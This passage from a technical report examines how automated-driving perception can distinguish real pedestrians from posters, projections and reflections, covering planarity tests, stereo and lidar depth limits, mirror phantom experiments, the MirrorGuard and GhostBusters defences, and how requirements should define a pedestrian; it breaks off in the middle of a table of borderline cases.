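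If half the points lie on one plane, three random points will all come from it one time in eight, so RANSAC is almost certain to find the plane in a thousand attempts. The result depends much more on how close a point must be to count as lying on the plane. The program sets this limit at the average distance between neighbouring points plus a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, reconstruction errors make a poster look bumpy, and if it is too large, the front of a real body counts as flat.

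The researchers measured this trade-off in a simulator, using photographs of people on flat blocks and 3D models of people. The table gives their results when 80% of the points had to lie on the plane.

| Tolerance | Real people kept | Posters parallel to the camera rejected | Posters at 45° rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 80.4% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 100% | 80.8% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.1% |
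| 0.03 | 86.4% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 0.04 | 81.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 76.4% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.05 caught the last 2% of the angled posters but discarded almost a quarter of the real people. Lowering the required share of points had a similar effect. With that share at 40% and the loosest tolerance, the program kept only 31% of the people.

To test the program on real scenes, the researchers used a smartphone to photograph 46 people, nine of them moving, and 30 depictions. The program correctly kept 45 of the people (97.83%) and rejected 26 of the depictions (86.67%). With so few depictions, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The researchers also chose the final settings by trying several on these same scenes, which tends to make the results look better than they would be on new ones.

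The program kept 182 of 185 people in recordings that a research vehicle had made around the University of Sydney's campus. This sample was larger and more realistic, but it contained no pictures of people, so a program that never discarded anything would have kept all 185.

The researchers also replaced the plane-fitting step with PointNet++, a neural network that classifies clouds of 3D points. It rejected 98% of the depictions but kept only 54.5% of the people, and 22.2% on the Sydney data. The comparison is weak because the network was trained on ModelNet, a collection of 3D object shapes, rather than on noisy reconstructions of street scenes. A network trained on such reconstructions might do much better.

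### Where the planarity test fails

The program can classify a person standing close to a wall as background, because RANSAC finds the wall if the filter leaves enough of it in the box. Gomez-Donoso and colleagues suggest tracing each figure's outline instead of using a box, which would take more computation. They also found that the method tends to fail on reflections in shop windows.

Filtering is harder because structure from motion recovers the shape of a scene but not its size, so the filter's limits have no fixed value in metres. The same setting could remove a wall half a metre behind one person and keep a wall half a metre behind another. A car could correct this by using its wheel sensors to measure how far it had driven between frames.

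The rule about the plane's angle causes a different problem, because it can class a figure printed or projected flat on the road as a real pedestrian. The program measures the angle between the vertical and a line perpendicular to the plane, and treats the plane as upright if the angle is between 25 and 155 degrees. The researchers reason that a plane outside that range is too close to horizontal to be a depiction, so the program classes the figure as real. This rule kept the program from rejecting at least one real person in the Sydney data whose movement had distorted the reconstruction.

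On the smartphone scenes, the rule seems to have made the program accept more posters as people. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a required share of 50%, the program rejected 93.1% of the depictions without the rule and 73.3% with it. The share of people it kept rose from 89.2% to 100%, although the second group also included the nine moving people. The program probably classified the posters as people because the largest plane in some of the boxes was pavement. Oddly, the researchers list the opposite error among the method's limitations, saying that floor points make it classify everything as background.

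The rule would also seem to accept a figure projected on the road, because the figure's points lie on a horizontal plane, which the program takes as the sign of a real pedestrian. The researchers did not test projections, so this is an inference from the published rule. The rule should reject a figure projected on a wall, as it does a poster.

Height would be a better check for projections on the road, because a projection has no height, while a standing person rises well above the surface. The height threshold would have to be low, however, because the system must also detect someone lying in the road.

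Structure from motion is also weakest straight ahead, where it matters most. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in eight frames of video shot at 30 frames a second. Suppose a figure is 20 metres away at the first frame, with a wall half a metre behind it, and the camera's focal length is 1,200 pixels. If the figure is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, its points shift about 1.7 pixels more than the wall's over those frames. If it is only half a metre to the side, the difference is about 0.3 pixels, which matching errors can easily hide. The method therefore works better for a poster on the pavement than for a person in the car's lane.

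### How far stereo cameras can measure a body

Two cameras mounted side by side avoid that weakness, because they view the scene from different positions at the same moment. A point appears at slightly different places in the two pictures. This difference, called disparity, is

d = f × B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the point. Yao and colleagues use the same formula to convert measured distances into disparities. Rearranged, it gives Z = f × B / d. Differentiating this shows how far a small matching error δd shifts the measured distance:

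δZ = Z² × δd / (f × B)

The depth error of a stereo camera pair grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. For cameras with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, mounted 0.3 metres apart, and software that matches points to within a quarter of a pixel, the error is 7 centimetres at 10 metres, 28 centimetres at 20 metres and 1.7 metres at 50 metres. These cameras can resolve a half-metre gap between a person and a wall out to about 27 metres, and 25 centimetres of body depth out to about 19 metres.

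The second range is optimistic for a person facing the car, because the cameras capture only the near side of the body. If the visible surface varies in depth by 12 centimetres, the limit falls to about 13 metres. A person walking across the road with arms and legs apart is easier to distinguish from a flat surface. Averaging many points can reduce random errors, but not errors that affect the whole figure, such as those caused by blurred edges.

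The car has to decide whether to brake before it reaches its stopping distance, which is

v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 46 metres from 80 km/h. At 50 km/h, these cameras can detect the gap between person and wall about 6 metres before the car must begin its stop, which leaves 0.4 seconds to use the information. They can't measure the depth of the body until it is too late to stop in time.

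At 80 km/h, both measurements come too late. To resolve 25 centimetres at 46 metres, the same cameras would have to be about 1.8 metres apart, roughly the width of a car. A longer focal length or more precise matching would also help, but the system would still need about six times the precision.

Published work suggests similar ranges. *On the Importance of Stereo for Accurate Depth Estimation* (2018) reported accurate geometry to at least 30 metres on KITTI, a driving dataset, but for whole street scenes rather than the relief of a body. *HPERL* (2020), which presents a method for estimating people's poses, gives the distance from the car to relevant pedestrians on a pavement as 5 to 50 metres. Stereo cameras like those in the example could test only the nearer of these pedestrians for flatness.

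Beyond that range, a poor depth measurement could lead a system to discard real people. At 40 metres the example cameras have a depth error of about 1.1 metres, so a person, a poster and the wall behind them could all fit the same plane. If developers loosened the plane tolerance to allow for this error, the test would class almost everyone at that distance as flat. The software therefore needs a third result, "cannot tell", for figures it cannot measure well enough.

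Distance measurements can still expose some pictures at long range. A figure's calculated height is proportional to its measured distance, so a 3% error in distance gives a 3% error in height. The example cameras could therefore measure the height of a 3.4-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away to within about 10 centimetres. The system could then rule it out as a person, but this check would not help with life-size adverts.

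The position of the feet gives another check. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) compares three methods for finding a pedestrian's distance, one of which assumes that the bottom of the detector's box touches the ground. Suppose a poster 10 metres away shows a figure whose feet are half a metre above the pavement. To a camera mounted 1.5 metres high, those feet would appear to touch the ground 15 metres away. If stereo cameras measure the distance as 10 metres, the figure is not standing on the ground. But a person on a step, or with their feet hidden behind a parked car, would produce a similar mismatch.

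### Depth estimated from a single image

Single-image depth models could run the planarity test without a second camera, but they may give a printed figure a solid shape. Developers have trained the latest models on tens of millions of images, according to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey of the field. The models learn cues such as shading, perspective, texture and the way one object hides another, as *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (2025) explains, and a good photograph of a person contains many of the same cues. *Playing for Depth* noted in 2018 that models should estimate a poster on a wall as flat, but that most had difficulty doing so.

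More recent models still make this mistake. Yao and colleagues tested several methods on 617 real frames of flat pictures, screens and painted surfaces. Depth Anything V2, which works from one image, was wrong by more than five pixels of disparity over 30.6% of the illusion area. RAFT-Stereo, which matches points between two cameras, was wrong by that much over 3.0%. The scenes were mostly table-tops and indoor walls, so the percentages may not hold for a picture on a bus across the road, but they suggest that printed surfaces mislead stereo much less than single-image methods.

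Software that relies too heavily on what it learned from ordinary scenes can still be wrong when it has several views. In the same test, DUSt3R and VGGT, two neural networks that reconstruct a scene from several images, were wrong over about 37% of the area. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards single-image cues. Having two cameras therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise posters.

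*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) combines single-image depth models with stereo matching. Single-image models cope better with blank walls, where stereo software has little to match, while stereo geometry is less easily fooled by pictures that create a false impression of depth. To test whether the combined method would rely on the wrong source, the researchers built a set of 26 illusion scenes. The paper shows Depth Anything V2, a single-image model, failing on two of these scenes.

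Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the single-image model itself. They trained a small addition to Depth Anything V2 to predict smooth surfaces inside marked illusions and to leave its other predictions unchanged. This cut their score for false relief by 94%. On the test frames from Yao and colleagues, which they had not used for training, the area with errors above five pixels fell to 6.6%. The scoring corrected the overall scale and offset of the predictions, so this shows that the model recovered the flat shape but not that it predicted the correct distance.

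A model that learns to flatten pictures could also flatten real people. When the researchers removed the part of the training that preserved depth outside the pictures, the model distorted real objects in the background. They had included street photographs with 345 pedestrians to guard against this, and in one of their examples a standing person keeps a solid shape. A stricter test for road use would measure how well the model preserves the depth of people standing directly in front of posters.

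Robots already use single-image depth around pedestrians. The delivery robot in the 2025 work and the guide robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* both combine it with a YOLO detector, and Milo also calibrates the depth estimates with lidar. Calibration can correct the overall distance, but it probably wouldn't remove false depth within a poster, because it adjusts all the estimates together rather than the shape of each figure.

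### What lidar returns from a printed figure

Lidar measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so a printed image can't make a flat surface appear to have relief, as it can with a single-image model. A poster should return points on one flat surface. Lidar also loses precision with distance much more slowly than stereo cameras do. *LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) compared ten lidars whose manufacturers stated a precision of about 2 to 3 centimetres. One manufacturer gave 3 centimetres at 20 to 60 metres and 10 centimetres beyond that. At 50 metres, where the example stereo cameras have an error of 1.7 metres, such a lidar could in principle measure the relief of a body.

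Carballo and colleagues placed two mannequins and flat boards covered in black velvet, white board or reflective sheeting at distances of 5 to 180 metres. Measurement error on the boards generally grew with distance, and some sensors had trouble with highly reflective surfaces at close range. The boards carried no pictures of people, so the study supports the general point about flat surfaces but does not test it on an advert. It dates from 2019, and newer sensors may perform differently.

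In a smaller experiment, reported in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023), a depth camera's error grew steadily with distance. A small lidar's error stayed below 5 centimetres out to 8.5 metres, then rose sharply as the lidar neared its maximum range of 10 metres. A manufacturer's stated range is therefore a poor guide to where a planarity test will work. Manufacturers also measure that range in different ways, according to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025).

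At long range, the main limit is the number of points. The 16-beam lidar in the comparison has 2 degrees between beams, which is about 1.7 metres at 50 metres, so only one beam may hit a person. Points from a single beam lie almost on one plane whatever they hit, so they cannot show whether a figure is flat. The 128-beam sensor, at its finest vertical spacing and with a horizontal spacing of 0.2 degrees, would put about 50 points on the same person.

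The number of points measured on a person varies widely in recorded data. *Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception* (2023) shows a pedestrian from KITTI with 364 points. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), the median was 51 points per person, and the detail was poor even within 10 metres. The system in *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) could detect a person with lidar at up to 64 metres, but the paper took 20 metres as the range with enough points for its measurements. A system may therefore detect something long before it has enough points to determine whether it is flat.

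A camera's bounding box also contains background, so using it to select lidar points brings back the problem of the nearby wall. The 2023 work on false positives shows such a case. Lidar makes the problem easier to solve, because a half-metre gap between a person and a wall is many times the sensor's measurement error. Software could separate the person's points from the wall's before testing either group for flatness. It could also look for a jump in distance at the figure's outline, which a real person usually produces and a printed one does not. A flat cardboard cut-out would also produce this jump, so the system would still need the flatness test.

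Lidar also records how strongly each pulse returns, which can vary with the printed surface. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) measured this intensity on a flat target with four strips that reflected between 4.3% and 90% of the light. A printed figure might appear as a pattern of strong and weak returns on a flat surface. The pattern could differ from what a camera sees, because these lidars use infrared light, which an ink that looks dark may reflect well. A detector that relied heavily on intensity could still mistake the pattern for a person, though no experiment here tested this.

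Other things can also cause lidar detectors to report people who aren't there. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examined detectors that use roadside lidars. In one dataset, 60% of the false detections were at spots where the detector reported a person in at least half of all frames, compared with 19% of the correct detections. This suggests that fixed objects caused many of the errors. The researchers lowered the score of detections whose points fell in places that were occupied in at least 40% of the frames. This works for a sensor that records the same scene all day, but a passing car would need a map of such places. The method could also lower the score of a real person who stands still for a long time.

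### GhostBusters and projected figures

Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters to detect projections with a camera alone. It takes an object that a detector has already found and passes different parts of the image to four small neural networks:

- The light network receives the brightness of the object, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- The context network receives the surroundings with the object masked out, and estimates whether such an object belongs there.
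- The surface network receives the object in full colour, and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- The depth network receives the movement of each pixel between frames, which is larger for near things than for far ones.

Another network combines the four results and classifies the object as real or phantom. The depth network learns patterns of movement that usually go with solid or flat scenes, rather than measuring distance in metres.

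Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters had a true positive rate of 99.4% and a false positive rate of zero. "Positive" appears to mean a phantom, so the system caught almost all the projections without rejecting a real object. The researchers tested it on road signs, filming real ones from a car at night and projecting others onto nine surfaces. The results therefore do not show how well it would separate people from projected pedestrians, or from printed adverts in daylight.

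The true error rate could be higher than the measured rate of zero. The test set had 5,108 images, and only some of them showed real signs. Even if all of them had, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. The training and test images came from the same collection, so they probably shared streets and surfaces, and performance in a new city could be worse.

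Two of the four networks would probably help less with pedestrians than with road signs. A printed poster in daylight reflects light as a coat or a wall does, so the light network would have little to detect. Context would also help less, because signs stand in predictable places, whereas a person can appear almost anywhere, including in front of a poster. Depth should help more, because a real person is not flat, whereas a real road sign is as flat as a projected one. Developers would have to retrain the system on people and pictures of people to find out whether the gain from depth outweighed the losses from light and context.

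Even a reliable depth measurement may not stop a car from braking for a printed or projected figure. Nassi and colleagues believe the Tesla in their projection experiment braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what the camera detects even when the other sensors find nothing. If they are right, a second camera or a lidar would have changed the result only if Tesla's software had let a depth measurement override the camera's detection of a pedestrian.

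## Why do reflections pass depth tests, and what gives them away?

A test for flatness can reject a poster but not a reflection in a flat mirror. The parts of the reflected body appear at different distances, so two cameras, a moving camera and a lidar all measure the depths of a solid person standing behind the mirror. This explains why the planarity test of Gomez-Donoso and colleagues tended to fail on shop windows. To recognise a reflection, the software needs information about the surface in front of the figure.

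### Where a reflected person appears to stand

Light leaves a flat mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. If the rays from one point on a body are extended backwards in straight lines, they meet at a single point behind the mirror, the virtual image. For a mirror that passes through a point m₀ and has unit normal n (an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface), a point q has its image at

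q′ = q − 2((q − m₀)·n)n

The term (q − m₀)·n is the perpendicular distance from the mirror to q. Subtracting it once along n moves q onto the mirror, and subtracting it again moves q equally far behind the mirror.

The formula for the image's position, q′, does not include the car's position, so two cameras place the image at the same spot, and it stays there as the car moves. A lidar pulse travels to the mirror, on to the person and back the same way. The sensor calculates distance from half the travel time, which gives the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the person. This equals the straight-line distance to q′.

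The image in an upright mirror is also as tall as the person and stands at ground level, so it passes the checks on height and foot position that catch some billboards.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead of a car and 2.5 metres to its right. A shopfront runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the right of the car, and for now its glass acts as a perfect mirror. The pedestrian is 1.5 metres in front of the glass, so the reflection appears 1.5 metres behind it, inside the shop, 20 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to its right. In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the two figures are about 180 pixels apart, and a detector may well report two people.

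The image also reverses movement towards or away from the glass. If the pedestrian steps towards the road, the image moves deeper into the shop, and if the pedestrian walks towards the shop, the image moves towards the road. The image can never come through the glass, but prediction software that doesn't account for the glass might extend the image's path into the car's lane.

### When the image lands on the car's path

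A reflection in a shopfront usually appears inside the building, where the car can't go, but glass at an angle to the road can make it appear in the car's lane. Suppose a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side, and a pane turned at 45° stands 15 metres straight ahead. A lidar pulse travels 15 metres to the pane, then reflects at a right angle and travels 6 metres to the pedestrian. The lidar reports a person straight ahead at 21 metres. If the pedestrian walks towards the lane, the image appears to walk along it towards the car.

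A pane across a straight road would itself be a reason to brake. But at a T-junction, the pane may belong to a building that faces the car, and the car will turn before reaching it. Software that uses the planned route can disregard a figure beyond the turn, but an AEB system that assumes the car will keep to its current course may treat the same figure as directly in the car's path.

A reflected image can fall on the car's planned route when the car is about to turn a corner. Suppose the shopfront in the first example ends 15 metres ahead, where a side street begins, and the car is about to turn right into that street. A pedestrian stands on the opposite pavement, 20 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, 10 metres from the plane of the glass. The image appears 20 metres ahead and 14 metres to the right, in the middle of the side street. The car might brake for the image even though the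 pedestrian is on the far side of the main road.

This image can be identified as a reflection when it vanishes at the edge of the glass. That happens after the car has driven 13 metres, when its line of sight to the image passes the end of the shopfront. A real person in the side street would come into clearer view as the car turned.

### Reflections in the car's own bodywork

Many cars have wide-angle cameras at the front, at the rear and on both door mirrors, and each camera also films part of the car's body. Polished paint can reflect a passer-by clearly enough for a detector to report a person there. Because that person seems to be touching the car, a system that doesn't filter out the detection might brake hard.

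Curved panels form smaller images that lie closer to the surface. If a panel bulges equally in all directions with a radius of 2 metres, a person 3 metres away has an image 0.75 metres behind the paint and a quarter of the person's height. A system that measured the distance to the image could work out that the figure was only 43 centimetres tall and reject it. Real panels curve more in one direction than the other, so they also distort the figure.

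A simpler remedy is to mask the bodywork, which fills almost the same part of every frame, so that the detector ignores it. Engineers need a separate mask for each camera and car model, and a mask can become inaccurate if the camera shifts in its housing. A neural network that classifies each pixel as bodywork or surroundings can redraw the mask. A mask that extends past the door could hide a child standing beside the car.

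### A car that stopped for its own reflection

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested whether a mirror could make a real vehicle stop. They placed mirrors beside a route in a closed car park and on an adjacent campus road, then drove past in a test car with a roof-mounted lidar. The lidar recorded a cluster of points behind the mirrors, where nothing stood. Larger mirrors produced denser clusters.

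The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, which classified the densest cluster as a vehicle with 74% confidence. When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h, it stopped for the phantom either before the turn or partway through it, depending on the mirror's angle. The researchers also hid a traffic cone by putting a mirror in front of it, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free road.

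These trials show that a reflection can pass through a whole driving system and stop a car, at least at walking pace, in dry weather and with one family of lidar. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), which later used recordings from the experiments, identifies the phantom as the test car's own reflection. No one has shown the same result for a reflected pedestrian.

Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at where the phantom appeared and found no temperature difference from the surroundings. This check may work less well for people. Ordinary glass largely blocks the long-wave infrared that thermal cameras use, so a real person behind a shop window would also leave no clear heat signature. Glass can also reflect some of a passer-by's body heat, which could make the reflection look warm.

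The researchers also suggested comparing the lidar with a camera, assuming that only the lidar would detect the phantom. But a camera near the lidar would capture a reflected person in the same mirror and in almost the same direction, so agreement between the two sensors would not prove that someone was standing there.

### Three cues from the mirror

MirrorGuard is software that removes phantoms from lidar data before the driving system looks for objects. Three of the five researchers behind it had worked on the mirror experiments. It relies on three physical facts:

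- **The line of sight crosses the mirror.** A reflected point can appear only where the straight line from the lidar to that point passes through the mirror's outline.
- **The mirror is opaque.** A pulse can't go through it, so a point measured behind it must have come by another path.
- **Each reflection loses light.** A mirror that reflects a fraction ρ of the light returns only ρ² of the signal that the same object would give directly.

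The program searches each scan for large, flat, upright surfaces that are brighter than other things at a similar distance, then for groups of points behind such a surface and mostly within its outline. If a group persists over several scans and is dark or prominent enough, the program deletes its points and any neighbouring points that appear to belong to the same phantom.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings from the mirror experiments. They labelled 21,837 of the phantom's points by hand in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of them, with a precision (the share of removed points that belonged to a reflection) of 98.30%. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points.

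The researchers also switched off parts of the program, which shows how much each cue contributes.

| Version tested on the nine recordings | Phantom points removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight only | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Line of sight and opaque surface | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Full program | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Full program without the darkness tests | 89.2% | 97.8% |

Checking the line of sight alone finds nearly all the phantom points, but about two in five of the points it removes are real. Most of the improvement comes from checking that the points lie behind an opaque surface.

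In a simulator, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. At one of the two mirror angles, the researchers also added a car behind, which hit the stopped car in all five drives without MirrorGuard. The simulated phantom was a car, but in one drive Autoware briefly displayed what was left of it as a pedestrian.

To be accurate, the program holds back points in suspicious directions until it has enough scans to classify them. In the simulated drives, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. A real pedestrian walking in front of a bright, flat sign is in the same direction as the sign, so the program might delay the pedestrian's points too.

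A faster approach also gives the program fewer scans in which to confirm a phantom. In simulation, the program still worked at 30 km/h, but at 35 km/h it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the program needs four.

### From reflected cars to reflected people

The geometry is the same for a person as for a car, so the first two cues should carry over. The number of points is less certain, because a person has perhaps an eighth of the area of a car's side. MirrorGuard removed every phantom point from one of the nine recordings that had only about eight per scan, so a sparse phantom can be found, although this one came from the same site, sensor and reflected car as the others.

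Brightness could matter more. The recorded phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as other things at the same distance. A good mirror that reflects 90% of the light would still return 81% of the signal after two reflections, so much of the darkness probably came from the car's surfaces and their angles. Clothing may reflect infrared light much better. Roughly doubling the brightness of the phantom points reduced the share that MirrorGuard removed to 89.3% on the recordings and 81.6% in simulation. A person in a reflective jacket might be brighter still.

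In simulated drives with a real pedestrian beside the phantom, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's lidar points. A person measured with 50 points would lose at most three or four, which a detector could probably tolerate. The result doesn't cover a person standing partly behind the edge of the mirror, where MirrorGuard has to determine whether a pulse went past the mirror or bounced off it.

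MirrorGuard is not designed for curved or moving mirrors or for light that bounces off two surfaces, and the tests did not include rain or fog. Bouferroum and colleagues also ran it on two public recordings of city driving, one of the few checks on ordinary streets. As the car passed a row of shopfronts, MirrorGuard did not wrongly remove anything from the lane ahead. However, the recordings had no labelled reflections, so this did not test how well it detects them. The researchers leave glass facades as an open problem.

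### When the mirror is also a window

Ordinary glass undermines the most useful of the three cues because it reflects some light and lets some through. The same pixels may therefore show both a passer-by's reflection and a customer inside the shop.

How much light glass reflects depends strongly on the angle at which the light hits it. The table gives rough figures for one clean, uncoated pane, calculated from the standard reflection equations with a refractive index of 1.5. The last two columns compare each person's lidar signal with the signal the same person would return without the glass.

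| Line of sight | Light reflected | Lidar signal from a reflected person | Lidar signal from a person behind the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the glass | 8% | 0.6% | 85% |
| At 15° to the glass, as in the shopfront example | 37% | 14% | 40% |

When a lidar faces a shop window straight on, a reflected person returns so little signal that the sensor may not detect them. But a car's lidar usually scans the shops along its street at a shallow angle, where a person inside returns only about three times as much signal as a reflected one. A customer in a dark coat could then return less signal than a reflected passer-by in a light coat, so a weak signal does not reliably identify a reflection.

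For a camera, the lighting also matters. If the street is ten times brighter than the shop, a reflection seen straight on is almost as bright as a customer inside, and at 15° to the glass it is about six times brighter than the customer. At night, when the shop is lit and the street is dark, the customer stands out. Stereo software that assigns one distance to each pixel can give the distance of only one of the two people, and may switch between them from frame to frame. If a detector draws one box around both, discarding the box as a reflection also discards the customer.

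Distance can't distinguish a reflection from a real person behind the glass either. A customer standing 20 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to the right would be at the same point as the pedestrian's image in the first example. MirrorGuard's rule that nothing behind the surface can be real would wrongly treat that customer as a reflection. But clean glass often returns too few points to register as a bright, flat surface, so the program might not apply the rule and would then leave both the customer and the reflection in the data.

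Most lidars report only the strongest one or few echoes of each pulse. To study glass, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, modified a lidar to record the full waveform, which is the strength of the returning light over time. It is recorded in steps of about a billionth of a second, or 15 centimetres of distance. One waveform can contain separate peaks for the pane, an object behind it and a reflection. The researchers labelled the peaks in 24,412 frames from ten indoor and outdoor scenes, and trained a neural network to tell objects, glass, reflections and noise apart.

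They then tested an existing object detector on 102 frames recorded near glass. When the lidar kept the three strongest peaks, the detector reported 67.9% of the reflections as pedestrians. After the network removed the peaks it classed as reflections, this fell to 1.34%. This is the most direct evidence that lidar can reject reflected people, but the test was small and used the same sensor setup as the training data. The score also counts only reflections, so it does not measure how many real people the network removed.

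Ikeda and colleagues labelled reflections by comparing each peak with a 3D map of the scene. They counted a point in the area behind the glass as a reflection if it was more than half a metre from anything on the map. Under this rule, a real person who walked behind the glass after the mapping would also count as a reflection. Experts reviewed the labels and may have corrected such cases, but a test would need to include real people behind glass to show whether they are mistaken for reflections.

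This matters most for people who can quickly step out from behind the glass. Someone waiting behind the side panel of a bus shelter may be on the road two seconds later, whereas a customer deep inside a shop is no immediate concern. How a requirement should class people behind glass is a separate question, but the sensor must first distinguish them from reflections.

Movement can also reveal a reflection if the real pedestrian is in view. Software that knows where the glass is can calculate where the pedestrian's image should appear. If a figure stands there and mirrors the pedestrian's every movement, it is almost certainly a reflection. A customer behind the glass might stand in the same spot but would be unlikely to copy the pedestrian's steps. Neither MirrorGuard nor the full-waveform study tested this check.

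### A reflection as a sighting of a hidden person

Deleting a reflection removes a false obstacle, but it can discard the only sign of a hidden pedestrian. The system can instead move the detection to the person's actual position.

The formula for the virtual image makes this possible, because reflecting a point twice in the same mirror returns it to where it started. In the example with the 45° pane, the system would take the figure 21 metres straight ahead, reflect it in the pane and get a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side. The calculation needs a good estimate of the pane's position and angle. A 1° error in the angle would shift the pedestrian's calculated position by about 21 centimetres, and a 10-centimetre error in the distance to the surface, measured at right angles to it, would shift it by 20 centimetres.

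Even without the angle, the system can set an upper limit on the person's distance. The direct route to a person is never longer than the route by way of a mirror, so the person is no farther from the car than the image appears to be. In this example the image appears to be 21 metres away and the pedestrian is about 16 metres away. A system that recognises the figure as a reflection can therefore infer that someone is within 21 metres, even if it can't locate them.

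*Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to radar. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 5 millimetres, so a house wall that scatters visible light reflects radar like a mirror. The system finds walls and parked cars with lidar. It treats a radar detection as reflected if the detection lies behind such a surface and the line of sight to it crosses the surface between its two ends. MirrorGuard uses nearly the same geometric tests, but it deletes the detection, whereas this system mirrors it back across the surface to locate the hidden pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers demonstrated collision warnings for people not yet in direct view.

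The method relies on movement to separate faint reflections from the background, so it would probably miss a person standing still behind a van. It also assumes that the hidden person moves parallel to the reflecting wall, which suits a cyclist approaching along a side street better than a child running out between parked cars.

*Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) notes that earlier methods needed prior information about the surroundings or simple reflecting surfaces such as walls, while a row of parked cars has many small surfaces that radar alone maps poorly. Its method uses a camera to help interpret the radar points, then uses radar distances to correct the estimated positions of the cars' surfaces.

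## Should a requirement define a pedestrian by physical three-dimensional presence?

A person reflected in a parked car is a real pedestrian whom the system maps in the wrong place, while a person pictured on a poster is not a pedestrian at all. A perception requirement can treat these cases differently only if it defines "pedestrian" precisely. "Physical three-dimensional presence" describes a pedestrian well and excludes posters and projections. But if engineers read this definition as a rule that the car must measure three-dimensional presence before it reports a pedestrian, the car will ignore real people.

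### Three definitions

If a requirement defined a pedestrian as anything that looks like a person, a detector that reported every poster of a person would meet it. So would a detector that missed people who don't look like people, such as someone under a blanket or in a carnival costume. The definition would still suit a supplier of camera software, because a single frame shows only appearance. Annotators could label figures quickly without working out whether they were solid, and the software would never ignore someone because of a doubtful distance measurement. The carmaker could then use other sensors to filter out the posters.

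It is also hard to specify what a person looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls this a grounding problem, because a rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, torso and head relies on four concepts that nobody can specify either. It proposes specification languages closer to images, such as deformable part models, which represent a body as parts that can shift relative to each other. A better description of appearance would help a detector find people in unusual poses, but it would not exclude posters of people.

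A stricter definition is a human body physically present at the position the system reports. This includes people in wheelchairs, in costumes or on the ground, and excludes every kind of image. Testers can check it without relying on the camera frame, because they know where the people are on a test track.

A pedestrian's position matters because the car's duties depend on it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) puts a German rule on pedestrian crossings into a form that software can reason about. Under this rule, a driver must let a pedestrian cross, and so must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary. The paper treats being near the crossing as a sign that a pedestrian wants to cross, and it uses zones around the crossing, rather than a distance in metres, to determine who is near. If a poster in a bus shelter fell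 inside such a zone, a system that mistook it for a pedestrian would have to give way to it. The same would apply to a reflection that appeared in the zone, even if the real person was walking along the opposite pavement.

The widest definition covers any person or object in, or able to enter, the space the vehicle will use. Its advantage is that it includes buses, dogs and fallen mannequins, which a car shouldn't hit either. An illustration in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the edition before the current standard, models automatic emergency braking this way. The system brakes for any class of object when the probability that the object exists and the probability of a collision are both high enough, and the time to collision is short enough.

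ISO also gives an example in which misclassifying a road user causes no harm. A detector classifies a skateboarder as a pedestrian, and the software then rejects the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. A separate braking system, with its own sensors and processing, still responds to the skateboarder.

However, software can't tell whether an object is "able to enter" the car's space without knowing what it is, because a person at the kerb can step into the road and a bollard can't. If the software mistakes a figure on a bus shelter for a person, the figure would therefore still affect the car's driving. The crossing rule also applies to pedestrians, not to objects in general.

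A car therefore needs two requirements. One should define a pedestrian as a human body at the reported position, so the car can predict what people will do and give way to them. The other should cover anything solid in the car's path, whatever its class.

### Nine borderline cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases that are easy to get wrong. The last column shows what the car would have to allow for.

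| Case | Looks like a person | Human body at the reported position | In, or able to enter, the car's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus advert | Yes | No | The bus, if it could cross the car's path |
| Figure on a video screen | Yes | No | The screen, if it stands in the way |
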